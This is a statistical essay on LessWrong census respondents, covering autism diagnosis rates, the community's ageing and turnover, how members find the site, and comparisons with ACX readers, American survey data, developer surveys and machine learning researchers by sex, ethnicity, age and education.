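This is the best evidence on autism from any LessWrong census, because 1,409 of the 1,503 respondents answered the question. The margin of error for formal diagnoses is about 1.3 percentage points. The result is close to the 7.5% in Roko's combined polls, which suggests that his posts attracted fewer extra people with a diagnosis than his critics feared. The comparison isn't exact because he asked only about Asperger's.

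A diagnosis rate of 7% is roughly what one might expect from the AQ scores. *Theta-gamma phase amplitude coupling serves as a marker of social cognition*, a 2026 study of brain rhythms, included 49 volunteers with AQ scores above 20. They averaged 26.6, higher than the LessWrong average in 2012, and three (6%) reported an autism diagnosis.

Respondents seem willing to diagnose themselves with other conditions too, which makes the number of autism self-diagnoses less surprising. In 2014, there were 1.7 self-diagnoses of autism for every formal one, the same ratio as for anxiety disorders. The ratio for depression was 1.4.

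The 2016 diaspora survey repeated the diagnosis questions. In part three of the analysis, the organisers compared the rates of formal diagnoses with base rates from Wikipedia and concluded that only autism, ADHD and depression were clearly more common among respondents. They saw little need to make LessWrong more accessible to autistic people because they thought it probably already was accessible to them.

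Some respondents to that survey also joked about mental health. The organisers had added a fake community to the form to catch respondents who ticked everything. Three people claimed to belong to it, and a reader noticed that together they had reported the full range of psychiatric disorders.

The published results for 2022, 2023 and 2024 appear to include no question about autism, so the census can't show whether the rate has changed since 2016.

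### Comparison with other adults

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2020 that about 2.2% of American adults are autistic, including 3.6% of men and 0.9% of women. At those rates, about 3.3% of a group that was 88% male, like the 2014 respondents, would be autistic. The share of respondents with a formal diagnosis was about twice that.

The true difference may be larger, because the American estimate extrapolates from rates among children and so includes adults who were never diagnosed, while the 7% excludes them. Roko used a population rate of 0.36%, which now looks badly outdated and accounts for most of his very large ratio.

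A survey of Scott Alexander's blog readers, a different population that overlaps with LessWrong's, provides some later evidence. *Assortative Mating And Autism* (2020) used the survey to test the theory that two highly analytical parents are more likely to have an autistic child. It found no sign of this, although the sample was too small to rule it out. Respondents reported that 3.7% of their children were autistic, compared with a usual American estimate of 2.5%. Alexander thought the difference was consistent with the slightly higher rates of autism in higher social classes.

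Autism runs in families, so a community made up mostly of autistic people should have many more autistic children than the survey found. A moderately raised rate among parents would fit the result. If 7% of the parents were autistic and had a 20% chance of having an autistic child, and the other parents had a 2.5% chance, the overall rate would be 3.7%. The 20% figure is only an assumption, and the survey data are not very reliable. Alexander counted 71 autistic children from one question and 144 from another about how severe their autism was, and couldn't explain the difference.

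### Do online answers match clinical autism?

One commenter on Roko's third post had scored 37 on the AQ, above the average for diagnosed adults, but said that nobody he knew would consider him far from normal. A friend then took the test, answering as the commenter would, and got 27.

Banker, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of disagreement more carefully in the preprint *Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism*. *Nature Mental Health* published the final version as *Phenotypic divergence between individuals with self-reported autistic traits and clinically ascertained autism* (2025). The preprint describes three groups of 56 adults. Clinicians in New York had confirmed that everyone in the first group was autistic. The other two groups came from 502 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group had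 very high scores and the other very low scores on the Broad Autism Phenotype Questionnaire, which, like the AQ, measures autistic traits.

The high-scoring online group and the autistic group had about the same average score on this questionnaire, but the online group reported more social anxiety and more symptoms of avoidant personality disorder, in which people avoid others because they fear rejection. Among the autistic participants, questionnaire scores had no detectable relationship with clinicians' ratings of their autism (p = 0.42).

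The groups also differed in two games. In one, participants accepted or rejected offers to split $20, and rejecting an offer from one of the two teams could raise its later offers. The autistic group felt less control over that team than the two online groups, whose ratings were almost identical. In the other game, participants looked for a job and a home in a story. The autistic and high-scoring groups liked the characters equally little, but the autistic group was less friendly towards them than the high-scoring group, which was in turn less friendly than the low-scoring group.

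The games are weaker evidence than the questionnaires because no non-autistic people took part in person, so the setting could explain some of the differences. Most of the autistic participants who attempted the games played them inside a brain scanner, while the online groups played on their own computers. The lack of a correlation between questionnaire scores and clinicians' ratings is also less striking than it sounds, because everyone in that comparison was autistic, which narrows the range of scores, and a sample of 56 can easily miss a modest correlation.

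Other research suggests that the disagreement varies by sex. *Sex differences in autism spectrum disorder*, a 2026 study, found that autistic women tended to report more traits on the AQ than clinicians saw in them, relative to the rest of the group, while autistic men tended to report fewer. If that holds for LessWrong respondents, the AQ could understate the traits of some autistic men while giving high scores to many men who are not autistic.

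The study by Banker and colleagues mostly affects how to read LessWrong's AQ scores from 2010 and 2012, since some of the high scorers may be shy, anxious or awkward without being autistic. It has little bearing on the 98 people with formal diagnoses in 2014, because it did not select its online participants by diagnosis.

It is harder to judge whether the self-diagnosed respondents are autistic. *Identifying as Autistic Without a Formal Diagnosis* compared 147 adults who considered themselves autistic with 115 who had a diagnosis. The two groups reported similar traits, and more than 93% of each passed the threshold on a short screening questionnaire. These results are a reason to take self-diagnosis seriously, but both groups were describing themselves, so they don't show that a clinician would have agreed with the self-diagnoses.

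### Is the community largely autistic?

The evidence doesn't support the popular claim that most rationalists are autistic. Even if every self-diagnosis in 2014 was correct, 19% of the people who answered were autistic. For a majority to be autistic, 439 (38%) of the 1,143 people who answered "No" would also have to be autistic, even though people in the community had heard a lot about autism and were quick to diagnose themselves.

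Autism is probably at least twice as common among respondents as among other adults with the same mix of men and women, and many respondents who are not autistic have some of the same traits. This could partly reflect the large share who work in computing, since students of technical subjects also score higher on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ). The published figures don't break down autism by occupation, so they can't show whether LessWrong's programmers are more likely to be autistic than programmers elsewhere.

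## Has the group aged, and has the rest of its profile stayed the same?

The average LessWrong census respondent was 27 in 2011 and 32 in 2024. Because the average rose by only five years in thirteen, the group must have replaced most of its members. Even so, the respondents of 2024 look much like those of 2011, except that far more work in AI and far fewer are students.

| Census | Mean age | A quarter are at or below | Median | A quarter are at or above |
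|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 27.2 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| 2022 | 30.1 | 24 | 28 | 34 |
| 2023 | 30.5 | 24 | 29 | 36 |
| 2024 | 32.0 | 25 | 31 | 37 |

The mean age of respondents was about 27 in every census from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016, according to *2022 Survey Results*. People in their twenties made up about 60% of respondents in 2011, 49% in 2022 and 43% in 2023.

The rise since 2011 is far too large to be chance, because the margin of error on the 2024 mean is only 1.2 years. The increases from one survey to the next are less certain. The increase from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance, and chance would produce a jump as big as the one from 2023 to 2024 about 4% of the time.

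The group has aged most at its older end. In 2011, 10% of respondents were 38 or over, and by 2024 about a quarter were 37 or over. The youngest quarter has aged by only four years.

### How quickly newcomers replace old members

In 2023, Screwtape guessed that LessWrong was "a community people find and age out of", closer to a university campus than to the aging fans of a singer. The average age on a campus stays about the same because students leave as new ones arrive, whereas a singer's fans get a year older every year if the singer stops attracting new ones.

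The age figures mostly support his view. If the 2011 respondents had all stayed and nobody had joined, their average age in 2024 would have been 27.2 + 13, or about 40. The actual average was eight years lower. It has risen by 0.37 years per year, compared with no rise for a campus and a full year per year for the ageing fans.

The census also asks how long people have been in the community. In 2024, 142 of 257 respondents (55%) had been in it for five years or less and 56 (22%) for more than ten, so at most 22% could have answered the 2011 census. The median was five years in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It would have risen by almost two years over that period if nobody had joined or left.

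A simple model fits these answers fairly well. Suppose that one respondent in eight leaves each year and a newcomer takes their place. The share who have been around for more than *k* years is then:

share = (7/8)^*k*

This model predicts that 51% have been there for more than five years and 26% for more than ten, compared with 45% and 22% in the 2024 census. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, which is surely wrong, since newcomers who dislike a site tend to go quickly. It also counts people who still read LessWrong but no longer take the census as having left. Still, it gives an idea of how quickly people leave. After 13 years, about 18% of the original group would remain.

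Subtracting respondents' average time in the community from their average age gives their average age on arrival. It was 24.0 in 2022, 24.5 in 2023 and 25.4 in 2024. For 2012 it was 24 or 25, depending on which of that year's inconsistent figures for time in the community is right. So respondents in all four years had found LessWrong in their mid-twenties, on average, and most of the ageing since 2012 comes from people having been around for longer. Some of that was inevitable, since nobody in the 2012 census could have been a member for ten years. Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of, only started in 2006.

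Young people also continue to answer the census. The 2023 census had 47 respondents under 20, who were at most about five years old when LessWrong opened. Students were 19% of respondents in 2024, about half their share in the early censuses, but a group with no newcomers would have hardly any students left.

### An attempt to follow one age group

Screwtape tried to test turnover more directly with the 2023 results. If unusually many 20-year-olds had joined in one year and all stayed, they should show up as a bump at 21 in the next census and at 22 in the one after. He plotted the ages from every census he had data for and looked for bumps that moved.

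He found a promising match between spikes at ages 21 and 23 in the 2011 census and spikes at 22 and 24 in the 2012 census. But he couldn't follow them any further, and he spent hours trying and failing to turn the idea into a calculation.

The censuses probably had too few respondents for this to work. In 2011 about 650 respondents were in their twenties, or roughly 65 for each year of age. Chance moves a count of 65 up or down by about 8, so a bump needs to be around 16 people high to stand out. By 2022 there were only about nine respondents for each year of age in the twenties, and even fewer in the early thirties, the ages that people who were 21 in 2011 had reached. The gap between the 2016 and 2022 censuses also made a bump harder to track, because most of the change in ages seems to have happened in those years.

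He had slightly more luck with time in the community. The 2012 data had a spike at five years, which should have moved to 15 by the 2022 census. The 2022 spike was at 16 instead, and it moved forward again in 2023 and 2024. These could be the same people, since the 2012 and 2022 censuses were slightly more than ten years apart and people round their answers. But only 17 respondents in 2024 had been around for more than 15 years, so the spike consists of a handful of people.

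Another spike, at two years, appeared in all three recent censuses and puzzled him. It can't be one group of people, because their answers would have moved to three and then four years in the later censuses. People may like to answer "two years", or many may drift away soon after.

A better method would be to group respondents by the year they joined and compare each group across censuses, as analysts have done with surveys of effective altruists. The LessWrong census includes the question needed for this, so anyone with the raw data could try it.

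### Who came back to answer

The latest rise in age may reflect a change in who filled in the census more than a change in who uses the site. The share of respondents who had taken an earlier census rose from 25% in 2022 to 31% in 2023 and 52% in 2024.

Part of that increase was inevitable, because someone who joined in 2020 had little chance to take a census before the 2022 one but could have taken two by the time the 2024 one opened. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of returning respondents fell from 166 to 140, while the number who said they were new to the census fell from 349 to 119. Almost all of the drop in responses therefore came from first-timers, which makes sense if regulars look out for the census and everyone else needs a reminder.

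Returning respondents are presumably older, although the published totals don't give their ages separately. The effect on the average is easy to estimate:

change in mean age = change in returning share × age gap between the two groups

The share of returning respondents rose by 21 percentage points. If they are five years older than first-timers on average, this adds about 1.05 years to the average age, or two thirds of the 1.5-year rise. A gap of seven years would explain all of it. The share of married respondents also rose, from 20% to 27%, as one would expect in an older sample, but the increase in returning respondents could explain that too.

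This doesn't explain the earlier ageing. In 2022 nearly three quarters of respondents were taking the census for the first time, and the mean was already 30.1. It is safe to say that respondents are about three years older than in the early censuses, but the further rise to 32 is less certain.

### Has anything else changed?

The next table has one line from each earlier comparison. It starts in 2012 because the census asked most of these questions in a similar form that year.

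| Trait | 2012 | 2024 | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27 | 32.0 | Yes |
| Female at birth | 10.2% | 8.4% | No |
| Transgender women | 1.4% | 5.1% | Yes |
| From the United States | 54.9% | 49.3% | Doubtful |
| White, not Hispanic | 85.5% | 77.9% | Yes |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 61.9% | 70.4% | Yes |
| Students | 40.6% | 18.9% | Yes |
| Working or studying in AI | 3.4% | 15.4% | Yes |
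| Atheists | 84.5% | 77.8% | Yes |
| Mean reported IQ | 138.7 | 137.4 | No |
| Formal autism diagnosis | 7.0% (2014) | no figure | Unknown |

Most of these traits have changed by more than chance would explain, but only two of the changes are large. The share of respondents in AI has more than quadrupled, and the share who are students has halved. The group was overwhelmingly male, white and atheist in both 2012 and 2024.

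Screwtape sums up each census by describing its median respondent. In 2022 he was a straight, monogamous, white American man of 30 who had left his family's Christianity and had been in the community for about six years. In 2024 he was 32, worked with computers and was otherwise nearly the same. Screwtape borrowed the idea from software companies, which invent a typical customer to plan a product, and uses it to think about who will come to a meetup.

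Few respondents fit the whole description, and in 2024 he checked and found that nobody matched it perfectly. A rough calculation shows why. If the traits were unrelated to each other, the share of respondents who were cisgender men, white, American, atheist and in computing would be:

0.806 × 0.779 × 0.493 × 0.778 × 0.577 ≈ 0.14

That is about one respondent in seven. The traits are probably related, so the real share could be much higher or lower. The same calculation for 2012 also gives 14%, because the growth of computing offset the declines in the other four traits.

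### The same people or the same way in?

The profile may have stayed stable because new people keep arriving by the same routes and so resemble those who left. The same people could instead be answering year after year, but the turnover figures and the answers about how people found the site, shown here as percentages, favour the first explanation.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
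|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction | 28.8 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Scott Alexander's blog | 9.0 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| A friend | 13.6 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| Another blog | 9.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| A search engine | 16.4 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 10.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| An effective altruism site | – | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Other | 13.0 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

In 2024, 102 of 260 respondents (39%) had found LessWrong through either Yudkowsky's fan fiction or Alexander's blog. The fan fiction accounted for about 22% of respondents in both 2012 and 2024, even though Yudkowsky finished it in 2015. Screwtape thinks it reached people who would never have read an economics professor's blog. Other fiction by rationalists has brought in only about 1% of respondents, so recruitment through fiction depends heavily on one unusually popular book.

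A steady route in can outweigh whoever was there at the beginning. Suppose that men make up a share *s* of the original members and *r* of all newcomers, and that a fraction *d* of members leaves each year regardless of sex. After *t* years, the male share is:

male share = *r* + (*s* − *r*)(1 − *d*)^*t*

In 2009, 97% of respondents were male. If 90% of newcomers were male and one member in eight left each year, the male share after 15 years would be just under 91%. The original members would by then have almost no direct effect on that share, but they could still have a large indirect effect, because they wrote much of what attracted the newcomers.

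A small core of long-standing members could also persist while others come and go. The only hint of this in the census is a weak positive correlation (0.19) in 2022 between time in the community and regular meetup attendance.

The ways people find LessWrong may now be changing. The fan fiction's share fell between 2023 and 2024, though the drop is only borderline statistically significant, and Screwtape wondered whether its era was ending. Among the newest members in 2024, he counted nine who had come through Alexander's blog and eight through the fan fiction. His list of newcomers has 42 people, but only 26 respondents said they had joined within the past year, so he may have included people who left that question blank.

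If the blog becomes the main route, LessWrong is unlikely to become more varied. In 2012 the fan fiction brought in a somewhat higher share of women than the other routes, and the blog's readers are mostly men.

### A check against Alexander's readers

The ACX survey of those readers is a useful check on the census because it is about 20 times larger, but the two are not independent. In 2022, nearly half of LessWrong respondents (88 of 184) had also taken that year's ACX survey. Among respondents to the 2025 ACX survey, 13% identified as LessWrongers or rationalists, and another 44% said "sorta".

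The blog's readers have aged much faster than LessWrong respondents. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports a mean age of 30.6 in January 2017, and Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025) reports 37.6 eight years later. That rise of seven years in eight is close to what would happen if hardly anyone new had started reading.

The second figure is approximate because Astral Codex Ten rounds ages to the nearest ten years in its public data to protect anonymity. If everyone from 35 to 44 becomes 40, the rounding adds about half a year to the average, so the true mean is probably nearer 37. Screwtape also gives a median of 40, but this only shows that the middle reader was between 35 and 44. Neither problem is large enough to cancel a rise of six or seven years. However, the blog moved to a new site in 2021 and may have gained older readers there.

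Effective altruists have aged too, from an average of 25 in 2014 to 29 in 2022, so LessWrong's ageing is probably not just a quirk of small samples. LessWrong seems to attract more young newcomers than Alexander's blog does.

Men were 87.8% of the blog's readers in the 2025 survey, with a margin of error of under one point. The share was similar among LessWrong respondents, at 89.3% in 2023 and 91.6% in 2024, so the share of women in the small LessWrong samples is evidently not much too low.

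They agree less well on ethnicity. The blog's readers were 86.8% white, about the same as LessWrong respondents in 2014 and nine points more than those in 2024. Screwtape's breakdown doesn't show how he counted Hispanic readers. If he counted them as white, the gap with 2024 is still about five points. The 2017 results show race only in charts, without figures that could be used to check whether the blog's readership has changed.

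### Compared with Americans in general

Screwtape did that analysis mainly to compare the blog's readers with respondents to the General Social Survey (GSS), which University of Chicago researchers have run among American adults since 1972. He used the readers to stand in for rationalists in general because there were so many more readers.

| Trait | ACX survey 2025 | GSS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 37.6 | 50.0 |
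| Male | 87.8% | 44.6% |
| White | 86.8% | 70.3% |
| Black | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 87.7% | 36.1% |
| Students | 10.6% | 2.7% |
| Retired | 4.3% | 24.1% |
| Not religious | 77% | 27% |

He warned readers to be suspicious of his figures because an AI model had written most of the code and he was new to working that way. He was puzzled that women made up 55.4% of the GSS sample, when they are about 51% of American adults. The Black share is also higher than in the population. This is probably because he used the raw answers. Some groups are easier to reach than others, and he doesn't mention applying the weights that the researchers publish to correct for this.

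Two other results need care. Married people were 44% of the blog's readers and 41% of the Americans, and single people were 33% and 32%. The close match surprised Screwtape, because another 27% of the Americans were divorced, widowed or separated, and the ACX form had no such options. In the GSS, "single" meant never married, so the two figures for single people aren't directly comparable. The Americans also seemed more worried about AI, with 68% somewhat or extremely worried, compared with 43% of the readers. But Screwtape realised that the GSS question was about AI taking people's jobs, while the ACX question was about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

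The large gaps in sex, education and religion would remain after any of these corrections. But the GSS includes many people who would never fill in a long online form. In 2017 Alexander tried a closer comparison by paying about a hundred people in the United States and Britain to take a slightly edited version of his survey through Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. They were 68% male and 72% white, and 64% were atheists or agnostics. With so few people, each figure could be off by nine or ten percentage points.

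These workers were much more male and less religious than the GSS sample, so part of the gap between the blog's readers and the American public probably comes from differences between people who answer online surveys and people who don't. The share of men still differs by 20 points between the workers and the blog's readers.

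## How do respondents compare with technology workers and academic machine learning researchers?

LessWrong census respondents are about as old and as educated as the programmers who answer other online surveys, and a larger share of them are women. But men make up a much larger share of respondents than of American technology workers in official counts. Respondents differ most from machine learning researchers in national origin, because nearly half of the authors at one of the field's main conferences took their first degree in China.

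The official figures on technology workers are American. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reported on the high-tech workforce, which it defines as people in technical jobs in any industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes yearly figures for software developers, based on a household survey.

The volunteer surveys are international, like the LessWrong census. The best known comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2022) gives the gender of 70,853 people. A year later the company dropped that question and all other demographic questions except age and country, telling users that this was to simplify the survey (Stack Overflow, 2023). *Stack Overflow Didn’t Ask How Bad Its Gender Problem Is This Year* (2023), an article in WIRED, noted that 92% of the 2022 respondents were men and three quarters were white or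 European, and that the company had admitted it had "considerable work to do".

Two surveys of web developers still cover gender and ethnicity. State of JS's *Demographics* (2025) describes people who use JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. State of CSS's *Demographics* (2026), from the same organisers, describes people who use CSS, which controls how those pages look.

Most figures for machine learning come from counts of conference authors, many of whom work for companies rather than universities. WIRED and the Canadian company Element AI counted the women among authors at three leading conferences in 2017, and Element AI later did the same for 21 AI conferences in 2018. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced where authors with papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference earned their first degrees. Stanford University's 2021 AI Index gives the ethnicity of people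 living permanently in the United States who completed AI PhDs there in 2019.

| Trait | LessWrong census, 2024 | Developers in volunteer surveys | US high-tech workforce, 2022 | Machine learning and AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 11.7% | 5.2%, Stack Overflow 2022 | 22.6% | 12% of authors at three conferences, 2017; 18% at 21 conferences, 2018 |
| Age | Median 31 | Median about 30, Stack Overflow 2022 | About 52% are 40 or over | – |
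| White | 77.9% (not Hispanic) | About 75%, Stack Overflow 2022 | – | 45% of new US-resident AI PhDs, 2019 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 11%, State of JS 2025 | 9.9% | 3.2% of new US-resident AI PhDs, 2019 |
| Black | 1.5% | 2%, State of JS 2025 | 7.4% | 2.4% of new US-resident AI PhDs, 2019 |
| United States | 49.3% | 20.4%, Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) | All | 18% of NeurIPS authors by first degree, 2022 |
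| China | At most 3 people | 0.9%, Stack Overflow 2022 | – | 47% of NeurIPS authors by first degree, 2022 |
| India | 1.1% | 7.2%, Stack Overflow 2025 | – | 5% of NeurIPS authors by first degree, 2022 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 70.4% | 67.0%, Stack Overflow 2022 | – | – |
| Atheist | 77.8% | – | – | – |

Respondents to the State of JS survey could tick several ethnic groups, so its percentages in the table are shares of all the boxes ticked. Even with Asian graduates (22%) included, the figures for AI PhDs don't account for about a quarter of graduates, so the true white share was probably well above 45%.

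### Is LessWrong more male than the other groups?

Women made up a smaller share of LessWrong respondents in 2024 than of technology workers by the EEOC's high-tech figure, but a larger share by Stack Overflow's. Of the 273 people who gave their gender, 32 were women. There would have been 62 at the EEOC's rate and 14 at Stack Overflow's.

Transgender women account for much of the reason LessWrong has a higher share of women than Stack Overflow. Without them, women are 6.6% of LessWrong respondents, and chance could explain the difference from Stack Overflow's 5.2%. Stack Overflow's figure also includes an unknown number of transgender women, so its share of cisgender women is presumably lower than 5.2%.

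Stack Overflow asked about gender, and 91.9% of its respondents were men. The comparable LessWrong figure is therefore the 81.3% of respondents who are men, not the 91.6% who were male at birth.

Most other volunteer surveys of developers have about the same share of men as Stack Overflow's. *A Look at Gender Demographics in the Developer Community* cites a figure of 93% men from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In State of JS, 589 of the 10,573 people who gave their gender were women (5.6%). State of CSS is the exception, with 385 women out of 3,606 (10.7%), about the same share as on LessWrong.

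LessWrong respondents are probably slightly more male than machine learning researchers. In the 2024 census, the share of women was between 8% and 16% after allowing for the margin of error. That range includes the 12% for the three leading conferences but not the 18% for the wider group. In the 2023 census, 15.5% of respondents were women, and the range of about 12.5% to 18.5% includes the 18% but narrowly excludes the 12%.

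The conference figures are also old, and they rely on guessing gender from names, which often fails for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey of North American university departments is a better source. It puts women at a little over a fifth of new PhDs, though that covers all of computing, not just machine learning.

### Why volunteer surveys find so few women

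Official counts try to cover everyone who does a given job. Large American employers have to report the sex and race of their whole staff, and government household surveys pick addresses at random. A woman who maintains payroll software and never reads a programming forum is as likely to be counted as a man who spends his evenings on one.

A volunteer survey reaches a site's heavy users much more easily than its occasional ones. Stack Overflow recruited respondents to its 2025 survey mainly through messages on its own site, blog posts, newsletters, banner advertisements and social media (*How do you feel about the length of the survey this year?*, 2025). Heavy users were therefore more likely to notice it. Advertisements on Reddit brought in under 2% of respondents.

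The size of the resulting gap is easy to estimate. There are 0.29 women for every man in the EEOC's high-tech workforce, and there were 0.056 among Stack Overflow's respondents in 2022. If the EEOC's ratio held everywhere, then:

women's chance of taking part / men's chance = 0.056 / 0.29 ≈ 0.19

A woman in technology would be about a fifth as likely as a man to appear in the survey. The real difference is probably smaller. Stack Overflow found a higher share of women and non-binary people in the United States than in any other country, so the American ratio is probably too high for the rest of the world. The high-tech workforce also includes technical jobs other than programming.

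A survey's topic can also affect who responds. State of Devs, from the team behind State of JS, asked about developers' pay, health and working lives instead of a programming language. According to CSS-Tricks' *What I took from the State of Dev 2025 survey* (2025), 15% of the survey's 8,717 respondents were women, compared with 6% in earlier surveys. The profession can't have changed that much between surveys, so the topic or the advertising must have brought in different people.

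For most purposes, the Stack Overflow survey is a better comparison for the LessWrong census than the EEOC's figures. Both surveys are international, recruit mostly from their own users, and include students, hobbyists and people without a job. The EEOC's figures leave out people outside the United States, who make up half of LessWrong's respondents, and also leave out full-time students.

Stack Overflow's figures can show whether LessWrong has a smaller share of women than another website popular with programmers. But if the same things put women off both sites, the two shares will be similar and the comparison won't reveal this. Only the official counts can show how much lower the share of women is on either site than in the profession.

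Even so, Stack Overflow's survey is an imperfect match. Only about a fifth of its respondents are American, and the total number of respondents fell from more than 73,000 in 2022 to 49,009 in 2025. It fell again this year, to 30,903, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). As with the LessWrong census, the people who still answer may differ from those who have stopped.

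### How much of the male majority does occupation explain?

In 2024, 154 of the 267 LessWrong respondents who named a field worked or studied in computing. To estimate how many women a group like this would normally have, one can give the computing part the EEOC's 22.6% and everyone else the 47.3% that women make up of the whole American workforce:

expected share of women = 0.577 × 22.6% + 0.423 × 47.3% ≈ 33%

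That is 90 women out of 273, nearly three times the actual number. The observed share is 21 percentage points below the expected one.

The choice of figure for computing makes little difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that women are about a fifth of American software developers, and using that number lowers the answer by one or two points. Respondents' countries shouldn't change it much either, since women are just under a fifth of computing specialists in the European Union.

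The figure for the other fields matters more, and 47.3% is probably too high. Mathematics and engineering are among the most common fields outside computing on LessWrong, and both have a smaller share of women than the workforce as a whole. If the figure for the other fields is 30% instead, the expected share for the whole group falls to 26%, or 70 women.

The share of women is about 36 percentage points lower among LessWrong respondents than in the American workforce. Occupation explains 14 of those points under the first assumption and 22 under the second, or about 40% to 60% of the gap.

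The published results don't break down gender by field, but the totals show that occupation can't fully explain the low share of women. If all 32 women worked in computing, they would make up 21% of that group, roughly the normal share for the profession, and there would be no women among the mathematicians, lawyers, doctors, economists and others.

The remaining difference might be specific to LessWrong or might affect technical websites in general. One way to check is to assume that women in every field are as reluctant to take part, relative to men, as women in technology are to answer a developer survey. The next table shows the results for the most male and least male of the three surveys with gender counts.

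| Assumption | Expected share of women | Women out of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Official shares, other fields at 47.3% | 33% | 90 |
| Official shares, other fields at 30% | 26% | 70 |
| First row, adjusted for turnout as in State of CSS | 18% | 49 |
| First row, adjusted for turnout as in Stack Overflow | 9% | 25 |
| Actual 2024 census | 11.7% | 32 |

The actual figure falls between the two adjusted ones. LessWrong's shortage of women is therefore about what one would expect from a volunteer survey of people in these occupations, and can be explained without supposing that the site puts women off more than other technical websites do. The adjustment is crude, because nobody knows whether women lawyers avoid online forums as much as women programmers do. It also doesn't explain why women are so scarce on all these sites. Some of the reasons readers have suggested for LessWrong, such as sexist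 comments or a subject matter that interests more men, could apply to the others as well.

Occupation may not be an independent cause either. If boys are more likely than girls to grow up interested in computers and science fiction, that interest could lead them to both programming jobs and LessWrong. The calculation would then count an effect of the interest as an effect of the job.

### National origin and ethnicity

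LessWrong differs most from machine learning research in having far fewer people of Chinese origin. In MacroPolo's study, 47% of NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China. Among LessWrong respondents in 2024, 13 of 271 (4.8%) were East Asian, and some of them may be of Japanese or Korean descent or from families that have lived in America for generations.

Ethnicity is a better measure than country for this comparison, because researchers who have emigrated may name the country they live in now.

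The small number of respondents working in AI doesn't fully explain the shortage of East Asian respondents. In 2024, 41 respondents gave AI as their field. If 47% of them were of Chinese origin, that would be 19 people, more than the number of East Asian respondents in the whole census.

Poor English and the Chinese government's block on Google's survey forms are plausible reasons why few people in China answer the census, but they explain much less about why few researchers from China do. NeurIPS papers are in English, and many of their authors live in America. MacroPolo found that 38% of those at American institutions had a first degree from China, compared with 37% from the United States. Nearly all of them could read LessWrong and open the form. A likelier reason for their low numbers in the census is that few have come across the blogs, fan fiction and friends that bring most people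 to the site.

Few people living in China answer Western programming surveys either. In Stack Overflow's 2022 survey, 632 of the 71,771 people who said where they lived were in China. At that rate, a sample the size of the 2024 LessWrong census would include two or three people living in China, so it is not surprising that LessWrong's published country lists omit it.

There is only weak evidence that people of Indian origin are similarly underrepresented on LessWrong relative to machine learning. Five per cent of the NeurIPS authors had a first degree from India, and 3.7% of LessWrong respondents were South Asian, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 5% leaves out researchers of Indian descent who took their first degree elsewhere, so the real gap may be wider.

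Indians are more clearly underrepresented when LessWrong's respondents are compared with programmers. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 7.2% of respondents were from India, compared with 1.1% in LessWrong's 2024 survey. Part of the gap is due to LessWrong's large share of Americans, but it remains when Americans are excluded from both surveys. Indians are then 9% of Stack Overflow's respondents and 2% of LessWrong's (3 of 139, when Stack Overflow's rate would give about 13). A number that low would occur by chance once or twice in a thousand times.

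Even the Stack Overflow survey probably underrepresents developers in India. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* estimates that about 2.6 million of the world's roughly 19.6 million professional developers, or 13%, were in India in 2024.

About a third of software developers in the United States are Asian, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with at most 17% of American respondents to the LessWrong census. Asians are therefore underrepresented relative to the profession, even though many respondents are programmers.

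Occupation accounts for some of the shortage of Black respondents. The 2024 census had 135 American respondents, of whom about 17 would be Black if they matched the general population and about 10 if they matched the high-tech workforce. At most four were Black, and a count that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time at the high-tech rate. At most ten were Hispanic, when about 13 would be expected at that rate, but Hispanic people may be no scarcer in the census than in American technology. Both groups are about as rare in the census as among the new AI PhDs in the table.

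### Age and education

LessWrong respondents are younger than the American high-tech workforce. A quarter of respondents are 37 or over, while about half of high-tech workers are 40 or over. Respondents are similar in age to developers worldwide. The age groups in JetBrains' estimate put the median professional developer at 31 or 32, and the median respondent to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey was about 30. Web developers are a little older, with medians of about 34 in the State of JS survey and 37 in the State of CSS survey.

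The share with at least a bachelor's degree is also similar, at 70.4% on LessWrong in 2024 and 67.0% on Stack Overflow in 2022. Among Stack Overflow's professional developers, it was 75.9%. The two groups differ more in PhDs, which 8.8% of LessWrong respondents held, compared with about 3% of Stack Overflow respondents.

LessWrong is still much less academic than machine learning research, where most conference authors have a PhD or are working towards one. The table has no percentage for these authors because the conference studies report gender or country, not degrees.

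LessWrong also has a much larger share of people in AI than programming does. In 2022, 5.6% of Stack Overflow respondents who described their jobs ticked "data scientist or machine learning specialist", even though they could tick as many jobs as they liked. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 15.4% chose AI, though they could name only one field. Many data scientists don't work on AI, which would tend to make the Stack Overflow figure too high.

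### Autism and religion

In the 2014 LessWrong census, 19% of respondents said they had been diagnosed with autism or had diagnosed themselves. The nearest figure for programmers comes from the State of JS survey, where 1,538 people ticked "neurodivergent conditions" in a question about disabilities. Because people could tick several boxes, their share of those who answered can only be narrowed to between 15% and 20%. The category normally includes ADHD and dyslexia as well as autism, so autism alone is probably less common among these developers than on LessWrong. However, some autistic people don't consider themselves disabled and may have left the box blank.

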